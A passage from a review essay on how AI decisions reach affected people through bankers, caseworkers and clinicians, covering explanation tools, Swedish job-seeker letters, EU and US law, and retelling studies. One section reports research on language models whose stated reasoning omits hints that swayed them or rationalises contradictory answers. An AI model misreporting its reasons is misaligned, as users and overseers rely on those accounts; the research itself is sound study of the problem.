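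Günther and colleagues supported the cards with proofs and worked examples on public datasets. They left user studies to future work, so they did not test whether people could understand a card or explain it to someone else. They acknowledged that the SHAP card is more technical and hoped that others would design simpler ones. With the current SHAP card, a doctor would have to interpret a chart before having anything to tell a patient.

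### The Explanation Navigator

Customers will ask questions that a card's designers didn't expect and the card doesn't answer. If a banker says that debt counted most, the customer may ask whether paying off a credit card would be enough. The banker needs to recognise that a feature list can't answer that question, but Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found in *Explanation Navigator* that people often fail to recognise this.

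In one study, nine people without training in machine learning were interviewed about an application for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each: a feature list, a counterfactual and an ICE chart, which shows how one applicant's score would change if a single input varied and the others stayed fixed. No single explanation contained the answers to all four questions.

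People generally understood what was on the screen correctly. When it didn't answer a question, they tended to invent a rule that did. Four of the nine people used the feature list to work out what would happen if an input increased. One said of the inputs that had counted against the applicant, "their values were low and we need to increase them". Seven assumed that the inputs mentioned in a counterfactual were the most important.

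Putting all three explanations on one screen didn't reliably correct these mistakes, even though the answers were now there. People kept to their favourite explanation and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never pointed out what they had misread.

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed to do so. Suppose that someone looking at a feature list asks whether a higher income would raise the score. The software then takes four steps:

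1. It identifies what the person wants to know, which here is the effect of changing an input.
2. It compares the question with a stored description of what a feature list can and cannot show.
3. It explains that the list covers only the present score and so can't answer the question.
4. It shows an explanation that can, such as an ICE chart for income.

The chatbot uses a language model to interpret the question and write the reply, but ordinary software calculates the figures and draws the charts. When the explanation on the screen already contains the answer, the chatbot gives that answer.

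Xuan and colleagues tested the design online with 316 people. Each studied either feature lists or ICE charts for two applicants. One group had no chatbot, another had a version that stopped after the third step, and a third had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the questions, the right answer was that the explanation didn't show the information asked for.

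| Help during the practice phase | Feature list: share of the six recognised | ICE chart: share of the six recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People in the Navigator groups also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. Extra practice may explain part of their gain over the groups without a chatbot, which finished the study about six minutes sooner. It is unlikely to explain the difference between the two chatbots, because those groups took almost the same time. People who used the full Navigator still missed more than a third of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer.

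Participants took the test immediately after practice and answered for themselves, without having to retell anything to someone else. The result is still useful for staff training because the benefit remained once the chatbot was gone. A banker who has learned what a feature list can't show could explain that to a customer. The Navigator would be less practical during a conversation, since participants spent over seven minutes with it on average.

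### Narratives for a named reader

Software can also rewrite the explanation for each type of reader. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that turns SHAP values into separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. The system writes all three from one fixed file containing the prediction, the patient's data and how much each input contributed to the prediction.

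For each reader, one language model plans the text, choosing the order, tone and necessary cautions, and a second writes it. A third checks it against the file for invented facts, errors about whether an input raised or lowered the score, claims about causes, medical advice and unsuitable language. If the text fails, the third model sends it back, up to twice. In one stroke case, it rejected a patient text that listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a positive prediction, although that input had lowered the score.

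Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with simpler systems on diabetes and stroke predictions. Three commercial language models ranked the texts, and on average they ranked XstrAI's higher for both patients and clinicians. But XstrAI's patient texts preserved the evidence less well. When another language model extracted the direction of each input's effect from them, the directions matched the original 70 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for texts from a single prompt that merely named the reader as a patient. The mismatches may include directions that XstrAI left out as well as ones it reversed, but either way a patient would be missing part of the explanation.

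XstrAI deliberately leaves figures out of patient texts and moves inputs that a patient can act on, such as body mass index, nearer the top. The new order could help a patient decide what to do, but it could also make it seem that weight mattered more to the prediction than age when age mattered more. A doctor and patient reading their own versions might then disagree about the main reason. Software that reorders reasons should label the list as things the patient can change and keep it separate from the inputs that counted most.

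The patient texts also weren't especially simple. They averaged a twelfth-grade reading level (the last year of American high school), while one of the single-prompt systems produced patient texts at about a tenth-grade level.

Fifteen people rated the texts, five for each kind of reader. The lay readers gave the patient texts 4.2 out of 5 for understandability, 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. These results are preliminary because so few people took part. The survey also relied on readers' own reports of whether they had understood the explanation, and the experiments on error detection showed how misleading such reports can be.

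No one in the tests of the Navigator or XstrAI heard an explanation second-hand. To test this, researchers could have staff read an output and explain it to someone who hadn't seen it, then ask the listener what the decision was, why it was made and what to do next. Comparing the answers with the original output would show which conditions had been lost.

### A chatbot for benefits caseworkers

Nava, an American company that builds technology for government programmes, has tried out a chatbot with caseworkers who have to pass its answers on. They use it while helping families to find and apply for benefits. According to *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, Nava held more than 75 research sessions with caseworkers, experts and families while developing its tools.

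The chatbot is instructed to answer only from a hand-picked set of official documents, the same ones caseworkers train on. This should stop it from giving a Californian family the rules for Texas. If the documents don't contain the answer, it is instructed to say it doesn't know. That gives a caseworker something true to tell the client, which the bankers and drivers often lacked. However, a model can fail to follow its instructions.

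Each answer has a plain-language summary, followed by quotations from the rules. The language model writes the summary and lists the numbers of the paragraphs it used. Ordinary software then copies those paragraphs from the documents, so the model cannot invent a quotation. The model could still choose the wrong paragraph or summarise the right one badly. A link lets the caseworker read the passage in context. It remains uncertain how much quotations help people catch errors.

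Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that staff valued answers that arrived within seconds, while the client was still in the office, and included links, phone numbers and instructions they could share. But some caseworkers were afraid of passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. Even an exact quotation can come from a rule that no longer applies. Others missed local information that the chatbot couldn't provide, such as the addresses of nearby shelters, which may be what a family with nowhere to sleep needs most.

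*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers from six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. Offices that dealt with clients quickly used it more than those that worked with them over long periods. The most frequent users tended to work where managers and colleagues encouraged it. Since using the chatbot was optional, low use could mean that staff didn't trust it, but some forgot about it or already knew the answer.

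Satisfaction was mixed. Forty percent of respondents were keen to recommend the chatbot. Its Net Promoter Score, the percentage of keen respondents minus the percentage who gave low ratings, was 11, so about 29 percent gave low ratings.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 percent, based on the trial of food-benefit questions rather than conversations with clients during the pilot. The evidence on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' work less demanding was inconclusive, partly because few people completed the final survey. Nava was evaluating a product it had designed, although university researchers took part.

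The chatbot's answers averaged a tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level, above the recommended eighth grade but below the college level of the policy manuals. A caseworker can therefore give clients an exact quotation, which is too difficult for many of them, or a model-written summary, which is easier but still not suitable to read aloud to everyone.

The chatbot can answer in several languages, but Chen and colleagues found that caseworkers improved on its answers with their own knowledge of clients' languages and cultures. They list no outcome that measures what the clients understood. The exact quotation no longer protects the client once a caseworker has put the answer into her own words. If she leaves out an exception while translating a rule into Spanish, the client gets the wrong advice even though the chatbot's answer was correct.

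## True reasons, and the legal duty to give them

A banker can repeat a note about a refusal word for word and still mislead the customer if the reasons in it aren't the ones that led the system to refuse. She usually can't tell, because false reasons can sound as plausible as true ones. In some places the law requires institutions to give the real reasons, though it seldom mentions the employee who has to deliver them.

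### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation identifies what produced a decision, while a justification shows that the decision is right under the rules. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, calls these "descriptive" and "normative" explainability. One expert pointed out that describing how a system works doesn't show that its decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

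A justification for a decision can be sound without being what caused the decision. Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 45 percent of their income, and an applicant's payments come to 46 percent. The underwriting system refuses him, but mainly because he has moved house three times in two years. A language model that has his application and the policy, but not the system's calculation, writes that his debt payments are above the bank's limit. This is true, and the policy supports the refusal, but the system would have refused him even if he had no debts.

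The banker who passes on this reason hasn't been careless, but the customer may pay off his debts and be refused again. Nobody has told him that his moves counted, so he can't explain that he had to move because his landlords kept selling. And if people from one ethnic group move more often than others, the stated reason could hide discrimination from both him and the bank.

Even when a bank's policy supports a refusal, the customer needs the real reason for it to know what to change or what to dispute. The bank could fairly argue that the refusal should stand whatever prompted it, because the policy supports it and human officials also give tidier reasons than their real ones.

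Conversely, "The system refused you because you moved three times" may be exactly true and still a poor reason to refuse someone a loan, but the applicant can at least argue with it.

A bank can test a stated reason for a refusal by changing only that fact and running the system again. If the result stays the same, the fact didn't decide the case by itself, but it may still have contributed, since two factors can each be enough for a refusal.

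### Why a language model's reasons may be untrue

A language model can omit or misstate part of another system's reasons, as XstrAI's patient texts did, and its account of its own answer can also be wrong. It produces text one piece at a time, through calculations it has no dependable way of reporting. When someone asks for its reasons, it produces a plausible account the same way it produces any other text. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), for example, researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, a method taught in schools that justifies the answer but isn't the one the model used.

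The working a reasoning model writes before answering can influence the answer, but it can also leave out something that mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that included it, so a caseworker shouldn't take a detailed rationale as a sign of honesty.

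Another 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models on ordinary questions without hints. Each model was asked whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models gave the same answer and argued for it both times, so at least one of the arguments was a rationalisation. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

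The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet conflict less than they appear to. The hint experiment measured how often a model admits to an influence the researchers had planted. The second experiment could detect only rationalisations that led to contradictions, so it would miss a model that was consistently influenced by a client's postcode and never mentioned it. These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and neither experiment involved decisions about benefits or credit. An office that uses a newer model would have to test that model's reasons on the office's own cases.

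### Letters to Swedish job seekers

Stated reasons can also differ from the real process when no language model is involved. The Swedish Public Employment Service explains its decisions in letters that software fills in from a template. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* compares the wording of these letters with the process behind them.

The decisions concern Prepare and Match, a programme launched in 2020 that offers job seekers training or guidance. A neural network trained on 1.1 million records uses 26 kinds of information to estimate a person's chance of finding work within six months. The system combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed, then applies thresholds to class them as too near to the job market, too far from it, or suitable for the programme. The agency adjusts the thresholds from time to time, partly to keep enrolment within its budget.

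A typical letter tells the job seeker that the agency has compared their information with statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market". It then names the factors that mattered most "in your case", such as length of unemployment, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. A caseworker signs the letter but has instructions not to change the reasons.

The letters are right that statistics played a part, but they depart from the process in several ways:

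- They don't mention the thresholds. If the agency tightens them, someone can miss out on a place although nothing about their own situation has changed.
- They always put length of unemployment first, even though it has less effect on the result for people who have been out of work for a long time.
- They present the other factors as reasons for the decision, when the software has ranked them only by their effect on the estimated chance of finding work.

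The last of these can mean that a factor is given as a reason for a decision it counted against. The study describes a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40 percent chance of finding work. The system classes her as too close to the job market to need help. Her age lowered her estimated chance, which counted towards giving her help, but the letter would list age among the reasons for the assessment.

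The ranking is also uncertain. It comes from LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simple one around a single case. LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction, and the factors it ranks highest often differ from those that similar methods rank highest.

Caseworkers see a longer list of ten factors, but one said in an earlier evaluation that staff sometimes couldn't understand "what tilts the scale". To overrule a refusal, caseworkers must contact a special working group that rarely allows exceptions. Job seekers who are turned down receive written reasons only if they ask.

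The study contrasts these letters with a Swedish Social Insurance Agency letter reducing a person's disability compensation. That letter gave the rule (work capacity must be reduced by at least half), the fact (24 hours' work a week since January) and how the agency had applied the rule to the fact. The recipient could dispute the hours or argue that working them didn't show an improvement in health. The employment letters cite "unemployment duration" without saying how many months the agency has on record, so a job seeker can't check the number.

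The study proposes new wording that mentions the agency's "current enrolment criteria" and drops the list of factors. This would be more accurate, but it would give the job seeker nothing specific to dispute. Adding the recorded facts, such as "our records show eight months of unemployment", would help with that without saying which fact mattered most.

The study analysed a template and the agency's documents, so it shows that the letters can mislead, but not how often they do. It also has no data from job seekers on how they understood the letters.

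### How correct an explanation has to be

Methods like LIME are approximations, so an agency needs to know how much error people can tolerate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 online participants. Each saw a series of wavy lines that a simulated AI system had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured highlight was supposed to mark that stretch. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't find the right stretch without the highlight.

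The researchers shifted the highlight so that it overlapped with the right stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the system's decisions on 20 more without it. Guessing would have been correct 50 percent of the time.

| Correctness of the highlight | Decisions predicted correctly | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
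| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

During practice, only the group with fully correct highlights did reliably better than chance. In the test, the 85 percent group did too, averaging 12.5 points above chance with a standard error of about 2.5 points (0.179 ÷ √51). The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive (the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7), so a small error in the explanation might do real harm or none.

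The drop from 85 to 70 percent was clearer. In the two lowest groups, nobody predicted more than 75 percent of the decisions correctly. Even perfect highlights helped only some people, while others stayed near chance.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations. The ratings were related to how well participants predicted the system only when the highlights were fully correct. When the explanations were faulty, participants' sense that they understood the system therefore did not indicate whether they did.

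The percentages don't apply to a loan refusal, because an 85 percent overlap on a chart has no obvious equivalent in a written reason. The task was also made artificial to stop people from using what they already knew. A loan officer might recognise that a reason makes no sense, or might fill the gaps in a bad explanation with a convincing story.

### What explaining the model leaves out

Even a perfect explanation of a model covers only one step in a decision. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine for possible fraud. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person and led to 22 percent of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. The city stopped using it in 2021.

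The researchers used public documents and a method from safety engineering to identify five ways the whole process could go wrong. They then considered whether the best possible explanation tools would help.

| What could go wrong | Could explaining the model help? |
|---|---|
| The city collects poor or biased data | No. People have to decide which information is appropriate to use. |
| Staff can't interpret or correct the model's choices | Yes, partly. |
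| The city doesn't tell recipients that a model selected them | No. The city has to decide to tell them. |
| Recipients struggle to complain | Yes, if the explanation shows what they can do. |
| The model keeps selecting people whom the city has already cleared | No. The city has to change the process. |

The third problem undermines the two possible benefits. Recipients can hardly ask why a model selected them if they don't know that one was used. It is unclear whether the investigating officers knew either, so an officer might have told a recipient that the visit was routine and believed it.

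One standard method for producing counterfactual explanations suggested changing up to 70 pieces of information at once, too many for staff to relay or for the person affected to act on. A simpler model wouldn't have solved this, because with 315 inputs even a basic formula is too long to follow.

The analysis rests on Buszydlik and colleagues' judgement about a single system. They didn't test any explanations with staff or recipients, and they say that other systems would need their own analyses. But the Swedish letters fit the same pattern, because they left out thresholds that the agency had chosen and that were not part of the neural network. An honest account of either decision would include what the institution did before and after the model ran.

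### Data protection law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use their data, when it makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone. Under Article 15, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 22, where such decisions are allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, they can also ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

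In the leading case, a phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports a court finding that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

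The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula isn't enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The explanation must enable her to "understand and challenge" the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

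The words "actually applied" rule out a sound justification that wasn't the real cause. The standard also requires more than a bare counterfactual explanation. The borrower whose second income was missing from the bank's records would have to be told which income figure the system used, and could then correct it.

The duty to explain fell on the scoring company, although the phone operator had turned CK down. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* attributes this to the court's earlier SCHUFA ruling, under which a score counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. This puts the duty on the company that knows how the score works. But a customer will probably ask the shop assistant first, and the GDPR gives the assistant no right to the explanation.

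The right to human review also has a gap, because it covers decisions made solely by automated means. An institution can argue that it doesn't apply once a caseworker has approved the decision. SCHUFA weakens that argument where staff mostly follow the score. Arguably the same reasoning would apply to the Swedish caseworkers, who can overrule a refusal only through a special group, although SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sold to another.

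### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that score borrowers, assess benefit claims or screen job applicants. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 14** requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay alert to overreliance and override it.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer, which uses the system, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell affected people that it is using such a system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
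- **Article 86** gives affected people a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. It applies even when a human made the decision on the basis of the system's output.

The Act therefore treats intermediaries as overseers, not as people who explain decisions. A doctor who can overrule a scan reading fits that role under Articles 14 and 26. A banker who can't change a refusal isn't overseeing anything, so neither article entitles her to an output she can interpret. The bank may still rely on her to deliver the explanation it owes under Article 86.

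An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed much of this. For uses such as employment and access to essential services, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for Articles 14 and 26, replacing 2 August 2026. The amendment also requires organisations only to support the development of "AI literacy" among staff, where they previously had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

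Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because it is outside the postponed chapter. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated in 2026) gives that date for when most of the Act's rules took effect. Article 86 may have little practical effect for now, because the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed chapter applies, unless those systems change significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption covers every such system in use in December 2026. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A court could read these provisions differently, but a borrower turned down today would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

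National courts have asked the CJEU about the article in two references. The first, published in the Official Journal as *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025), comes from a dispute between a consumer and the phone company Yettel. According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the Bulgarian court asks whether it can demand the source code, and whether a consumer can insist on human review, possibly by a judge.

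In the second case, EU Law Radar reports, a court asks whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation by checking the AI system's result against their professional knowledge. Such a check would justify the result without explaining it. If the CJEU accepted it, a deployer could meet its duty without finding out why the system reached its answer. In May, Smith argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that neither case could succeed under Article 86, at least not yet.

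### The United States and the United Kingdom

American credit law has required reasons for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so the first output in the loan example, "Risk 31%, limit 25%, refused", would not be an adequate statement of reasons.

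The official commentary on the rule also requires true reasons. The lender must disclose the factors it actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. So the applicant who had moved three times should be told about his moves as well as his debts. However, the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against him. It can write just "length of residence", which is about as much detail as the Swedish letters contain.

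The lender owes these reasons to the applicant. Staff appear in the rule mainly as a point of contact, because a lender that doesn't send the reasons immediately must name a person or office that can supply them. The lender may give the reasons orally if it also offers to confirm them in writing, but the rule doesn't require it to prepare the employee who gives them.

British guidance comes closest to addressing intermediaries directly. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, includes the task of preparing "implementers" to deliver explanations. It advises organisations to teach these staff the basics of machine learning, its limits and the biases that affect how people use its results. Organisations can depart from this guidance. The binding rules, revised by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, require controllers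 to provide information, human intervention and a way to contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but they don't mention the staff who deliver those decisions.

The guidance also does not cover bankers who hand over fully automated refusals. It describes training for staff who are meaningfully involved in a decision, and clear explanations from systems that deliver results directly to the person affected. These bankers are not meaningfully involved in the decision, and the system delivers its result through them.

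| Rule | Who owes what, and to whom | Is the intermediary mentioned? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The controller owes the affected person an explanation and, on request, human review | Only as an unnamed human reviewer | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider owes overseers a system they can understand and override | Yes, if they oversee the system | From 2 December 2027 for credit, benefits and jobs |
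| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer owes overseers training, authority and support, and owes affected people notice | Yes, if they oversee the system | From 2 December 2027 for credit, benefits and jobs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an explanation | No | Since 2 August 2026, but apparently not for existing systems |
| US Regulation B | The lender owes the applicant specific reasons | Only as a contact | In force |
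| UK guidance | The organisation should prepare staff to explain decisions to the affected person | Yes, as "implementers" | Voluntary |

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object to detailed explanations for two main reasons. A scoring model can be the most valuable thing a credit agency owns, and a competitor that collected enough explanations could work out much of it. Explanations might also help people cheat. If a fraud detector reacts to a pattern of bank transfers, publishing that pattern would mostly help people who want to avoid detection. The experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed took this risk seriously, and one predicted that institutions that explained their decisions properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation".

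Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, argues that laws and practices need revising if they treat trade secrecy as an automatic reason to withhold information. CK could check her own data, which are not secret from her, without seeing the formula. A company that never has to show its reasons is also less likely to find out that they are wrong.

Whether gaming is a concern depends on what people would change. A borrower who pays off debt to get a loan has become a safer borrower, so the bank loses nothing by telling her that her debt counted against her. In Rotterdam, missed appointments were among the most important factors in the model, and a recipient who started turning up would be doing what the city wanted. The danger is greater when people can change a signal without changing what it stands for, for example by moving money between accounts.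 Withholding reasons doesn't prevent this either, because, as one of the experts pointed out, people who get a badly justified decision adapt to their own idea of how the algorithm works.

Under the CJEU's ruling, trade secrets are neither automatically withheld nor automatically disclosed. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. Data Protection Hub's summary of the judgment describes this as a closed procedure, in which the company can make its case without showing the material to the customer.

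This is a reasonable compromise for a serious dispute, but it is slow for everyday refusals. The Vienna court sent its questions to the CJEU in February 2022 and got its answer three years later, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month. The compromise also doesn't help frontline staff explain a refusal to the customer, because they never see information that the company shows only to a judge.

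## What the affected person understands

A true and complete explanation can still reach the affected person in a changed form, because she usually hears it second-hand.

### What changes in retelling

The note about the refused loan said that the system would have approved it if the applicant's income had been $47,000 and everything else had stayed the same. A banker can distort this by leaving out the condition that everything else stays the same, by softening the refusal ("you were very close"), or by adding certainty ("get to $47,000 and you'll be approved"). She can also invent a reason, as the ride-pooling drivers sometimes did, by saying that the bank is being careful this year.

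The best evidence is about omission and changes in certainty, and it comes from economic forecasts instead of AI outputs. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) asked people to listen to a one-minute forecast and paid them to pass it on faithfully in a voice message. Some forecasts predicted a rise and others a fall, and some sounded much more reliable than others. Other participants then heard either an original forecast or a retelling and reported what they believed. More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments.

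Retelling removed about a third of the information about what the forecast predicted, but about 90 percent of the information about how reliable it was. Weak forecasts sounded more certain after retelling and strong ones less certain, so listeners gave both about the same weight. Even among the longest tenth of retold messages, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30 percent mentioned reliability.

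When asked afterwards, people remembered how reliable the forecast was and said this mattered as much as the prediction, but it hadn't come to mind while they were speaking. When the recording screen showed a reminder to pass on both, the information about reliability no longer came through worse than the prediction.

A banker reading "31 in 100 borrowers like you would not repay" has similar information to pass on, so she may well drop the uncertainty first. A reminder on her screen during the conversation might help more than a fuller note. The forecasts weren't bad news for anyone, so the experiments give little evidence of how often staff soften a refusal to spare someone's feelings.

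### Clinicians who pass on AI results

Doctors and nurses already relay AI results to patients. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes focus groups with primary care staff about an AI tool that looks for a sign of a weakly pumping heart. Results could arrive when the patient had no appointment. The tool gave no reasons for its results, and staff had no guidance on how to report false positives. One clinician was uneasy about phoning someone to say they might have heart failure "because a computer said so". Another expected patients to ask why the doctor hadn't noticed the problem already.

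For *Evaluating a Clinical Decision Support Tool for Cancer Risk Assessment*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Chima and colleagues (2025) watched ten Australian general practitioners use such a tool during consultations. Each doctor held two consultations with actors playing patients who had lost weight without trying. A prompt in the medical record flagged the weight loss as a possible sign of cancer and recommended what to do.

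Some doctors used the prompt to discuss the next steps with the patient. Others treated it as a reminder of possible diagnoses and tests, or used it to reach a decision without mentioning it. A patient could therefore leave without knowing that software had influenced the plan. The prompt made some conversations easier and others harder, depending on how the doctor communicated. The study is only partly analogous because the tool applied clinical guidelines and the patients were played by actors, who can't show what a worried patient would have understood.

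Patients, health professionals and developers interviewed for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* agreed that patients would need help interpreting AI results. They thought the clinician might be the best person to give that help, but would need training and time.

A short conversation can at least make patients feel better informed. In a Turkish trial by Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, nurses spent five to seven minutes telling 60 patients awaiting surgery that AI may support clinicians but doesn't replace them, and that its information may not fit every patient. Another 60 patients had an equally long talk about routine preparation. The first group was less anxious afterwards (9.3 against 12.5 on the anxiety scale) and rated the information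 as clearer. But the patients knew which talk they had received, nobody tested their understanding, and no AI system was used in their care. The trial therefore doesn't show that a nurse can help patients understand a specific AI result.

### The same medical cases, with and without people

To measure how much people understand, researchers need cases with known answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used ten scenarios written by doctors, including one about a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

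When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, worse than the group without chatbots. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, no better than the group without chatbots.

In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69 percent of conversations, down from 95 percent. People often left out symptoms, and models sometimes misread what they wrote. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added any more symptoms.

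The figure fell by about half, from 69 percent to under 35. In many cases the right condition had appeared on the screen, but the person left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. About 39 percent of the conditions on people's final lists were correct, barely better than the models' suggestions.

Other evidence suggests that laypeople struggle to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' medical answers, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably.

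Bean and colleagues' trial is only an analogy for relayed outputs, because participants used the chatbot directly. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A trained caseworker might reduce both losses, since she knows which facts to enter and which answer fits the client. But she also has to retell the answer, and may lose part of it.

### Which step to improve

The same kind of arithmetic works for an output that passes through a worker. Let *a* be the probability that the output is right, *c* the probability that the worker accepts a right output, and *r* the probability that she notices a wrong one and corrects it. Let *t* be the probability that her account reaches the affected person intact. The chance that the person ends up with a correct account is then

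*P* = *t* × [*ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*].

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the output is right 85 percent of the time, and that the worker accepts 90 percent of right outputs and corrects 30 percent of wrong ones. The worker then has a correct account in 81 percent of cases (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.30). If 60 percent of those accounts are still correct after the worker explains them to the affected person, that person has a correct account in 48.6 percent of all cases (0.60 × 0.81).

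The table shows what happens to that 48.6 percent when one step improves and the others stay the same.

| Step improved | Result if the step improves by 10 percentage points | Result if its failures fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the output | 52.2% | 51.3% |
| Accepting right outputs | 53.7% | 51.2% |
| Correcting wrong outputs | 49.5% | 51.8% |
| Retelling | 56.7% | 64.8% |

Improving retelling helps most, partly because it affects every case, while correcting wrong outputs matters only in the 15 percent of cases where the output is wrong. Each extra percentage point of retelling accuracy adds 0.81 points to the result. Each extra point in the share of right outputs that staff accept adds *t* × *a*, which is 0.51 here. Improving acceptance would help more only if retelling were already more than about 95 percent accurate. If staff accepted just 70 percent of right outputs, roughly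 as the food-benefit caseworkers did, that threshold would drop to about 75 percent.

The calculation treats all failures as equally bad, which an agency might not. Workers miss a wrong output in 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5 percent of cases. With 60 percent retelling accuracy, about 6 people in 100 clearly understand an output that is wrong. Raising retelling accuracy to 80 percent would increase that to about 8, because staff would also explain wrong outputs more clearly. Halving the errors that workers miss would reduce it to about 3. An agency whose mistakes cause families to lose benefits might reasonably work on reducing missed errors first.

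The formula also assumes that the steps fail independently, but an unusual case may be harder for the system, the worker and the client alike.

### Teach-back

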